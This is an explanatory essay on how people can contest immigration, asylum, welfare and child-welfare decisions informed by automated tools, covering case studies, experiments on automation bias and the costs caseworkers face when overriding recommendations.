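# Contesting government decisions made on the advice of automated tools

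## How recommendations enter administrative decisions

An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on one person's case, such as whether to grant a visa, stop a benefit, detain a migrant or recognise a refugee. An official makes the ruling and is responsible for it, but increasingly the official opens a file that software has already processed. The file may contain a score, a place in a queue, or a one-page summary in place of a long interview. Any output that an official receives from a tool as advice is a recommendation, even when it looks like plain information.

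In *The Computer Says So*, a comparison of immigration tools in Britain, Canada and the United States, Schwarzmann (2024) recounts writing to software developers about "automated decision-making" and being told that their tools made only recommendations, not decisions. The distinction matters because data protection law in Britain and the EU keeps its strongest safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Those safeguards usually don't cover tools that only advise, as most do. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examined a survey of systems in European migration and asylum and found full automation only in approvals, such as Norway's approvals of some residence and citizenship applications. A person made the final decision in all other cases.

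### The people and the path of a case

The applicant is the person whose claim or status is at stake, and the caseworker is the official who handles the file and makes or prepares the decision. A reviewer is another official in the same authority who can reconsider the decision, while a tribunal is a body outside the authority that hears appeals. The supplier, often a private company, built the tool and will probably never deal with the applicant. People whom Schwarzmann interviewed worried that an authority could withhold information about its own reasoning, which it would otherwise have to disclose, by treating it as the supplier's trade secret.

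Refugee status determination is the procedure for deciding whether an asylum seeker qualifies for protection. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is, roughly, someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Documents rarely settle a claim, so the caseworker weighs the applicant's own account against country information, meaning reports on conditions in the place the applicant fled. The rule of non-refoulement underlies the procedure and forbids states from returning anyone to a place where they face persecution or serious harm. A wrongful return, unlike a wrongly withheld benefit payment, cannot be reliably put right.

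When a seventeen-year-old boy arrives in Britain without papers and asks for asylum, border officers first decide whether to treat him as a child. The Home office, the British interior ministry, plans to give them a computer's estimate of his age from a photograph, starting in 2027. The authority then registers him and puts his file in a queue, which software can arrange. In Germany, a program might also estimate his dialect from a recording, and several European states can seize an applicant's phone and use software to analyse its contents and produce a report on identity. A caseworker interviews him, reads the country information and writes a decision. Language models can now summarise both the interview transcript and the country reports. He can appeal a refusal, and the Dutch justice ministry has looked at using text mining to sort appeals. If he is granted asylum, an algorithm may help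 choose his town. The Netherlands uses one called GeoMatch to match recognised refugees with municipalities.

An applicant is unlikely to encounter all of these tools. *Digital Transformation of Asylum and Reception Systems* (2025), an update from the EU's asylum agency, reports that most of the countries it covers are at an early stage of adopting AI in reception or don't use it there.

The boy's two routes to an outside judge are a merits appeal and judicial review. In a merits appeal, the tribunal decides the case again on the evidence, so it can simply disagree with the caseworker. In judicial review, a court asks whether the decision was lawful and fairly made, so it can uphold a decision that is wrong. Some decisions that tools will soon inform can be challenged only by judicial review, the weaker remedy. Jha (2026) points out in *Classified Before Heard* that this is true of the age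 decision at the border, which the boy has no right to appeal. Yet that decision determines whether he goes into adult accommodation, whether he may face detention, and whether a responsible adult sits with him at his interview.

### Why authorities adopt the tools

The most obvious reason for using automated tools is the number of cases. *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border* (Winson, 2026) cites 111,084 asylum claims in Britain in the year to June 2025, up 14% on the year before. Appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average in the spring of 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* (2025). Applicants spend that time in limbo, and the state may have to pay for their accommodation throughout. A tool that actually shortens the delay is therefore worth having.

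Some tools seem to save time. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers who used an AI assistant to search country information spent 37 minutes less per case on that research than a comparison group. The trial was small (50 caseworkers used the assistant and 30 did not), and the caseworkers logged their own times. The evaluators wanted a larger sample before judging value for money. Schwarzmann accepts the appeal of efficiency but warns that litigation and reworking wrongly decided cases can cancel out the savings.

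Authorities also hope to make decisions more consistent, and their case is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because human asylum decisions set a poor standard. Costello and Duković, in Verfassungsblog's *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025), point to studies that found a high degree of arbitrariness and discrimination in American and French decisions. Border officers also do badly when they judge age by eye. Jha reports an official inspection of 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24, which included 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose cases local authorities later decided. The local authorities found that 22 of them were children, though the 29 were not a random sample, so this is not the general error rate. Officers make the opposite mistake too. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), the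 official guide to the planned tool, stresses that adults sometimes claim to be children, and Winson gives Home Office figures in which 43% of the more than 6,400 people assessed at the border in the year to March 2026 were found to be adults.

It is unclear whether the software would do better than officers. Jha describes a leaked Home Office evaluation, analysed by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, in which one system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when it worked from the poor-quality images typical of a border. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) adds that the Home Office's own tests found worse performance on some groups, notably Africans. A tool can also repeat the same mistake every time it assesses the same kind of face, while tired officers' mistakes vary from person to person and day to day.

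### Five kinds of output

Palmiotto sorts tools by their role in the procedure: triage, suspicion or evidence. It also helps someone contesting a decision to look at what the tool shows the caseworker, since a wrong score and a wrong summary affect the decision in different ways. These outputs fall into five kinds, though one system may produce several.

A risk score rates how likely it is that something is wrong. Since 2019 the Home Office has looked for sham marriages with a tool that gives engaged couples a green or red rating. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. The Home Office has disclosed that one of the risk factors is the age difference between the partners. The rating determines which couples officials examine closely, though it does not itself result in a refusal, and close examination produces inconsistencies that would not otherwise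 arise. Schwarzmann adds that an officer needs positive evidence to clear a flagged file, so it is easier to agree with the flag. A caseworker can also see the rating later if the couple apply for permanent residence.

Some tools only sort cases into queues. Britain's EU Settlement Scheme, set up after Brexit for European residents who wished to stay, received more than seven million applications. Software assigned them to caseworkers, sending the more complex files to more senior officers. The European Commission has treated such systems as low-risk, reasoning that an official who gets the wrong file will pass it on. Palmiotto disagrees, comparing them to triage in a hospital emergency room, where a patient who gets a green tag instead of a red one may come to serious harm while waiting.

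Britain's visa "streaming" tool, in use from 2015 to 2020, complicates the Commission's view. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated applications. Applicants of certain nationalities nevertheless waited longer and were more likely to be refused. That pattern alone does not prove that the sorting caused the refusals, and no court tested the point because the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before the hearing.

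Other tools propose an action. The Home Office tracks some migrants on immigration bail with GPS ankle tags, and a tool recommends whether a person should wear a tag, carry a device that is not fitted to the body, or have neither. According to Schwarzmann, who has represented people with tags, the published policy shows that the inputs include age, mental disorder, time already spent on the tag, compliance with bail and a "harm score" derived from the relative harm of criminal offences. The harm score feeds a recommendation on how long the tagging should last. Several further pages of the policy are blacked out. Such recommendations change results by setting the default, because an official who accepts one has little to explain.

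A default can also shift without any official changing their mind. US immigration authorities have used a computerised risk assessment since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people before their hearings. Researchers cited by the think tank Chatham House say that successive administrations adjusted the tool's variables and weightings to suit their policies, until it could in effect no longer recommend against detention.

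A match or a measurement enters the case as evidence. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters, won refugee status in Canada as Somalis fleeing sectarian and gender-based violence. Two years later the Canadian authorities took it away. The main evidence against them was a photo comparison by facial recognition software, which seemed to show that they were Kenyans who had entered on study permits under other names. The sisters replied with research showing that such software misidentifies Black women more often. The match made them look dishonest, but it was not evidence about danger in Somalia. Doubt about an applicant's honesty can be enough to defeat an asylum claim, because so much depends on the applicant's own word.

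Numbers can make this sort of evidence seem precise. The German dialect program produces a document for the file that gives percentages, such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic. British officials once relied on voice recognition to accuse tens of thousands of foreign students of cheating in an English test. According to Palmiotto, they cancelled visas and detained and deported some of the students before audits and expert opinion showed that the system was full of errors.

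The newest kind is the generated summary, such as the Home Office's tool for condensing asylum interviews. Ministers describe it as an aid that cannot decide a claim, which is formally correct. A legal opinion on the Home Office's summary and search tools, reported by EIN, observed that both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only point to the original. If a summary leaves out a threat or a date, it may contain no false sentence for anyone to catch, so a caseworker can weigh every point in it carefully and still rely on an incomplete account.

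### What contestability requires

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly as information sufficient for a person to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to do better next time, such as telling a borrower that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan. Recourse accepts the original decision, whereas contesting a decision means saying that it was wrong. The distinction is especially important in asylum cases because refused applicants cannot change their past.

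Information alone is not enough to get a decision reversed, however. In practice, contestability is the ability to find an error in a decision or in the output behind it, challenge that error and get the decision reversed. This requires four things.

To contest a decision made on a tool's advice, the applicant has to know that a tool was used. Schwarzmann reported in 2024 that the Home Office had never notified any of their clients about the use of one. The authority must also have kept a record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) states that "one cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded".

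The applicant then needs enough information to identify an error, and how much depends on the error. Landau and colleagues list several sources. The developers may have trained the system on bad data, or its rules may misstate the law. The data about the applicant may be false, incomplete or irrelevant. A caseworker may misread an unclear output. A probabilistic tool will also get some cases wrong even if nobody makes a mistake. An applicant can spot a wrong birth date by seeing the inputs, but the inputs won't reveal a rule that departs from the statute. To judge how far to trust a match, the applicant needs the tool's error rates.

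The objection then has to reach someone who can change the result. A helpline that can only read the decision back does not count, nor does a reviewer who may check the paperwork but not the substance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a duty to respond to substantial points, which is a useful test of whether anyone with the power to change the decision is considering the objection.

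Last, the remedy has to come in time. The boy who wins his judicial review after a year is by then too old to be treated as a child, and an applicant whom the state has already returned may not be alive to benefit. Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another, so even a superb explanation is useless if it arrives after the deadline for appeal. The conditions also have to hold for people without lawyers. Landau and colleagues note that many of those affected cannot pay for one and that free legal services have very limited capacity.

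### Why the caseworker needs the applicant

The caseworker's check and the applicant's challenge are connected, so if one fails, the other may not hold. A caseworker cannot correct an error without noticing it, and an applicant cannot point it out without seeing the tool's output.

Palmiotto reports that civil society groups have pointed out that several people often share one mobile phone, so analysis of its contents can lead to contradictory or wrong conclusions about the owner. Suppose an applicant's cousin used his phone for half a year, and the software's report now places the applicant in a city he has never visited. The caseworker could quickly correct the error if she knew about the cousin, but the report may not mention that anyone else used the phone. The applicant could explain, but he may not know that the report exists or what it says.

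EU asylum law already assumes an exchange of this kind, since it requires authorities to assess evidence individually and in cooperation with the applicant. Chatham House argues that officials have effective control over a tool only if they have the expertise and authority to reject its results, and other information to judge them by. In an asylum case, much of that information comes from the applicant. If an authority hides the output from the applicant, its caseworker therefore loses the help of the person most likely to know that the output is wrong.

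## Testing whether officers catch wrong recommendations

A caseworker who cannot ask the applicant about an output has to catch its errors alone. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it omits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Refusing a claim because of a false photo match, when the same file contains genuine school records, is an error of commission. Failing to ask about a death threat because a summary left it out is an error of omission.

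The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is right more often than its user. An official who rejects many recommendations may be careful or may just distrust computers. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong, and hardly anyone in a real office knows that. Experimenters avoid this problem by controlling the advice themselves.

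### Experiments with wrong or biased advice

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from an expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

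In another experiment they repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The researchers call this selective adherence: people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For an asylum seeker it may be the more worrying of the two biases, because the errors officials miss are the ones that hurt people they already doubt.

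The pair found neither selective adherence nor automation bias when they tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants who were unaware of the scandal.

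The result on automation bias concerns only whether officials accept a wrong prediction more readily from a computer than from a colleague. An official who accepts it equally readily from both shows no automation bias in this design, even though the official fails to catch the error.

Dutch police officers also followed recommendations selectively. For *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. Such officers would resist a recommendation that struck them as wrong, but would be much less likely to notice a wrong recommendation if they had made the same error themselves.

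In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, based mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI tool. In 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

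About a third of the professionals made their choices without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users followed its advice as readily as users of the fair AI followed theirs.

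The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Yet this weak influence changed who lost out, so officials can evidently ignore much of a tool's advice and still pass on its bias. Unaided professionals had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

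Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their measurements support a milder conclusion. Personal preferences affected choices no more with an AI than without one, so people seem to have brought the same preferences to the task either way.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which the advice was harder to resist. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. When simulated AI advice was biased, participants' choices mirrored the bias. The files gave no reason to leave out any particular one of the four equally qualified candidates, so participants had no evidence to weigh against the advice. A caseworker deciding a borderline asylum claim may have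 much the same difficulty.

### What an acceptance rate can prove

Authorities rarely run experiments, but their software can count how often officers accept a recommendation. Suppose officers receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and accept 970, a rate of 97%. They have caught at most 30 of the 100 errors, so at least 70 wrong recommendations have become decisions. The number is higher if any of the 30 recommendations they rejected were correct, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

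| Which 30 the officers reject | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 30 at random | about 3 | about 27 | about 124 |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 30 | 130 |

If officers reject recommendations at random, the office makes more wrong decisions than the 100 it would have made with no officers. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment, where giving a human a role made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

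Now suppose the tool is much better, and only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Officers who reject 10 accept 99% of the recommendations, and they may have caught every error. A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officers are checking a good tool well or not checking at all.

The number of recommendations officers reject becomes informative once someone knows roughly how many recommendations are wrong. If there are more errors than rejections, officers must have accepted at least the difference, however careful they say they were. The estimate of errors has to come from outside the ordinary workflow, for instance from experienced staff who decide a random sample of files without seeing the tool's output, or from tests with planted errors.

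The most useful comparison is between how often officers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. Officers who reject 30% of each are not distinguishing between them. Totals can also hide selective adherence, where officers follow recommendations more readily for some groups than for others. Suppose a test includes 100 wrong recommendations, split equally between applicants of two nationalities. If officers reject 30 of them, all for applicants of one nationality, they have caught 60% of the errors for that nationality and none for the other.

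### Poland and Catalonia

Two European tools had acceptance rates close to those in these examples. In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information about each person. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and about 30% of people were placed in the third profile, for which job centres had little to offer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

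The profile was supposed to be advice, and clerks could change it. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports in its article *Poland* that early statistics showed clerks doing so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely changed it mainly because they lacked time to consider the decision in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors.

If at least 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of the errors. It is hard to say whether that many were wrong. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the profiling algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that outsiders often can't tell whether such models rest on reliable data, because access is restricted.

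The clerks let 99% of the profiling tool's results stand, but they probably did not agree with all of them. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

The override rate may also have missed some disagreement. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, describes some clerks who treated the computer's result as final, others who used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. During the interview, clerks had to match the person's open-ended answer about their main obstacle to work with one of 22 options. A clerk who chose the option that would lead to a better profile would have influenced the result without overriding it. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system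 in 2018, holding that parliament rather than the government should have decided what data it used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a tool that rates an inmate's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff score the inmate on a list of risk factors, the program calculates a level, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the level fits. A Catalan justice department official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

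Unlike in Poland, some error figures are available to compare with that rate. According to a 2014 official report, the tool had rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. These three figures are consistent if about 11% of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, the tool would then have rated about 25 of the 110 who reoffended as low risk, and about 380 of the 890 who did not as medium or high risk. Roughly 400 ratings would therefore have been wrong, while validators who depart from the tool in 5% of cases change only 50.

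The figures suggest that the validators could not have corrected most of the ratings that failed to match what the men later did, but it would be unfair to conclude that they overlooked 350 visible mistakes. The 95% is one official's estimate, and it refers to a later version of the tool than the 2014 figures do. More importantly, a medium rating for a man who never reoffends may have been reasonable when he received it, since most people with a one-in-five risk of reoffending never do.

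The tool's quality is still in dispute. Euronews (2024) reported that an audit by Eticas found deficiencies in RisCanvi, which by 2022 had directly affected the cases of roughly 7,713 people. The Catalan government told the newspaper Ara that an audit it commissioned in 2023 found a "robust predictive capacity", and government sources put the success rate at 75% to 80%. If that range is right, the tool is wrong in at least a fifth of cases. Validators who still agreed with it 95% of the time would leave at least three-quarters of those errors in place, even if every disagreement corrected an error.

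### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's errors comes from a glitch in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. A very high predicted risk that the authorities would remove a child from home produced a "mandatory" flag, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that the glitch had fed wrong data into the model. Most displayed scores were close to what they should have been, but some were badly off.

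De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score screeners saw with the score they should have seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Screeners paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory flag before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, and 57% of the cases given that flag by mistake.

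That nine-point gap is real but modest, and screeners still accepted more than half of the mistaken flags. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because a case that should have scored just under the threshold is still far from safe.

Screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families whose referrals the screeners had sent on. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals and 15% of the rest. The screeners had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect. Even when the tool showed a placement score more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate a high-risk case as when the flag appeared.

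De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what helped the screeners catch wrong scores, but they suggest several conditions. The screeners heard the call and had the access and time to check the underlying records, which still held the correct data. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. The tool also showed them only a number. If it had displayed the data behind the number, they might have spotted the glitch sooner, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

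An authority cannot count on these conditions lasting. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later case study of child abuse hotline screening, discusses staff experience and notes that child welfare agencies struggle to retain staff. As workers are replaced, a larger share each year will have learned the job with the score on the screen.

Later work on the Allegheny tool looked at race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) calculated that if the county had followed the tool automatically between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. The screeners, who had the tool's advice but made the decisions, investigated 50% and 43%, which cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 7. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found much smaller disparities in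 the screeners' decisions than in the algorithm's. However, the tool had not narrowed the disparities that existed before its introduction, even though reducing racial bias was a large part of the county's reason for adopting it. A smaller gap is a good sign about discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the screeners chose the right children to investigate.

### Watching caseworkers disagree with a score

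Records of decisions don't show what officials were thinking, but transcripts of their discussions give better evidence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to see a risk score, which they opened only after discussing the report and forming a view. The meetings took place before the Covid-19 pandemic, soon after the tool was introduced.

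The score changed the decision in just two cases. Both times the team had meant to close the report, saw a high score (16 and 20) and decided that someone should look further. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." In other cases, caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one called "useless", and dismissed scores they disagreed with, usually by saying that the tool put too much weight on a family's past or could not take the context into account.

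Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, since the tool did not take the current report into account. Others rested on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers expected high scores for families in which a parent had a criminal record, but the model didn't use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials. Nobody knew which scores were wrong, so the transcripts can't show how many errors the teams caught. No caseworker in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with the team, the same pattern as among the Dutch police officers.

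The Douglas County teams were not deferential, perhaps partly because they had already committed to a view that they could compare with the score. A caseworker who reads a summary before reading the interview has no such view yet.

### What carries over to asylum work

The field evidence above all concerns scores, flags and ratings. There is much less evidence on officials who work with text from a language model. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, concludes that language models on their own do not replicate the way caseworkers reach decisions through repeated discussion and set procedures. It also warns that workers may over-rely on the models, and that restrictive contracts with suppliers can make it hard for workers to find out about them. These findings are good reasons for concern about tools such as the Home Office's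 interview summaries, but they do not measure how many errors caseworkers catch.

Laboratory experiments can establish causes. Gaudeul and colleagues assigned the two AIs at random, so they could attribute the turn against women to the generic one, which would be impossible with Poland's override statistics. But the experiments cannot supply a rate that applies to an asylum office. A participant who compares twelve pairs of strangers on a screen has no backlog and no supervisor, and no one will be deported because of the answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on a tool, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. An asylum caseworker has long files and deadlines but must also give written reasons that a tribunal may read, so it is hard to guess whether caseworkers would over-rely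 on a tool more or less than participants do.

It is also hard to establish whether an asylum decision was right. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison, and those predictions could be checked against what happened. An asylum authority seldom learns what happened to someone it sent back, and no one ever finds out what would have happened to someone it protected. Tribunals overturn some refusals, but only for people who appeal, and sometimes on evidence that the caseworker never had. They hardly ever see a wrongly granted claim unless the authority contests it.

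Caseworkers, like the researchers, lack information about outcomes. In follow-up interviews, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions or the AI's had turned out, so they could not judge either. A hotline screener at least has colleagues who visit the family, but an asylum caseworker may accept the same kind of wrong recommendation for years without any sign that it is wrong.

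Some errors in an asylum case can be checked, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that a person could in principle find out, from forecasts, in which even a perfect assessor will sometimes be wrong. An asylum decision contains both. Nobody can verify a prediction that a man will be safe in Mogadishu until he goes there. But a caseworker can check whether a summary has left out the threat he described at his interview, as long as she still reads the transcript.

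## Disagreeing with a recommendation as a caseworker

A caseworker who reads the interview transcript and finds a threat that the summary left out still has to act on it. If the tool's recommendation conflicts with what she found, she needs to override it, which means deciding the case on her own judgment. An authority that calls its tool advisory has to allow this, at least formally. How often caseworkers override the tool depends partly on how much harder that is than agreeing with it.

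### What an override costs

A caseworker needs no particular reason to agree with a recommendation. To disagree, she must first notice something odd, which she will only do if she looks at the file before she clicks. She then has to find a source, since a supervisor is unlikely to accept a hunch, and that may mean searching old correspondence or calling a colleague. She also has to write a justification, which in some offices quality-control staff read and can object to. If she declines to detain a man and he later disappears, the file contains her note explaining why she thought the computer was wrong. A colleague who followed bad advice is safer, having only done what the system proposed. The Polish clerks who almost never changed an unemployed person's profile were short of time and afraid of their supervisors, so both the extra work and the risk of blame weighed on them.

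Because rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting one, a workload target can limit how many a caseworker rejects. In an invented example, a caseworker must clear 40 recommendations in a seven-hour day. Accepting one takes her 8 minutes, including a quick look at the file, and rejecting one takes 33, because she has to find the source and write it up. Forty acceptances would fill 320 of her 420 minutes. Each rejection takes an extra 25 minutes, so she has time for four. If the tool is wrong about six people that day, she must let at least two errors through or miss her target, even if she notices all six. If she rejects four, her manager would see a rejection rate of 10% and might mistake it for the tool's error rate, although she rejected only as many as she had time for.

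### IPIC's accept and reject buttons

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out people for immigration enforcement. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* puts its caseload at roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal. IPIC works from predefined "business rules", according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), which summarises the campaign group's complaint to the data protection regulator. The International Bar Association's description of the tool as AI-powered may therefore be misleading.

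A business rule is a fixed condition that people write in advance. The Home Office withholds the details of IPIC's rules, but one might suggest removal if a person has no open application and holds a valid passport. A tool of this kind doesn't learn from past cases, so its errors come from badly written rules or wrong data. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to thousands of cases in which Home Office records listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status.

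IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments. The training materials that Privacy International obtained also mention bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme.

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a training guide for staff who deal with migrants reporting to the authorities, describes the process screen by screen. The officer chooses a region, a type of action and a range of reporting dates, and can narrow the search by nationality. IPIC then lists the people it recommends for that action, and the officer works down the list from the top. Opening an entry shows the person's details under tabs, including one on vulnerability. The officer has to decide whether IPIC "appropriately recommended the case" and can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

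To accept a recommendation, the officer selects "accept", confirms, and books the action in Atlas, a separate case management system. To reject it, the officer must also answer the question "Why do you want to reject this case?" by ticking at least one reason from a list. If none fits, the officer ticks "reason not listed" and writes an explanation. Filling in the box for further detail is optional, though the guide calls it "desirable". The officer must also give a reason for the third option, placing the case on hold, but not for accepting.

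Privacy International reports that officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The materials it read also cover "returns", the Home Office's term for deportations. In the reporting guide, at least, the explanation can be a single tick, which seems unlikely to deter an officer who has found a real error.

The missing reason matters mostly because it conceals how much an officer read before accepting a recommendation. The guide requires officers to check the person's records before accepting or rejecting, but they have to indicate their thinking only when they reject. An officer who accepts after reading twenty pages of case notes leaves the same answer on these screens as one who accepts after reading only the person's name.

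According to Privacy International, officers also have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance, which favours the tool's recommendation. There may be an innocent explanation, since accepting a recommendation can lead to an irreversible action. But that would be a reason to make officers pause before accepting, and they seem to have to do more on screen to reject a recommendation than to accept one.

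The Home Office can defend its human review by pointing to its instructions. Officers must look at the person's record in the main case systems and "not just IPIC" before they decide, and should pay special attention to the notes fields. That is good advice. Suppose the Home Office refused a man's asylum claim, and he has since sent in new evidence that a colleague recorded only as a typed note. An officer who follows the instructions would find the note, which a rule that reads fixed fields could easily miss.

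Officers may not have time to follow the instruction. Privacy International argues that "punishing targets and casework backlogs" make it tempting to approve recommendations without much thought. This is a reasonable suspicion, but Privacy International gives no workload figures to support it. In evidence reproduced by the Information Commissioner's Office, the Home Office has described the wider Business Rules programme as a way to make enforcement more data-driven and save staff time. A tool can legitimately save time by finding suitable cases for officers. If it also shortens their reviews, they are probably reading less of each file.

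Officers have fewer choices with the related tagging tool described earlier, which helps the Home Office review every three months whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International found that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation. The harm score, which sets the total length of monitoring, is calculated automatically. An officer could therefore reject a recommendation to keep the tag without changing how long the person will be monitored in total.

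### Quality checks on a Dutch welfare tool

Avola helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Like IPIC, it runs on rules, which are a coded version of the benefits legislation that legal experts have checked. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola only supports the caseworker, who makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people to study the context of that decision, and six of them mapped it in workshops. Four of the eight worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen (officials who mediate citizens' complaints) and two for civil society organisations.

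One participant, a legal adviser, pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may not have time to disagree with Avola, and they may have to write a report justifying any disagreement, which quality assurance staff check. The adviser was describing likely pressures as an outsider, and none of the eight participants was a caseworker who used Avola. The study therefore shows one way the safeguard could fail, but not how often it does.

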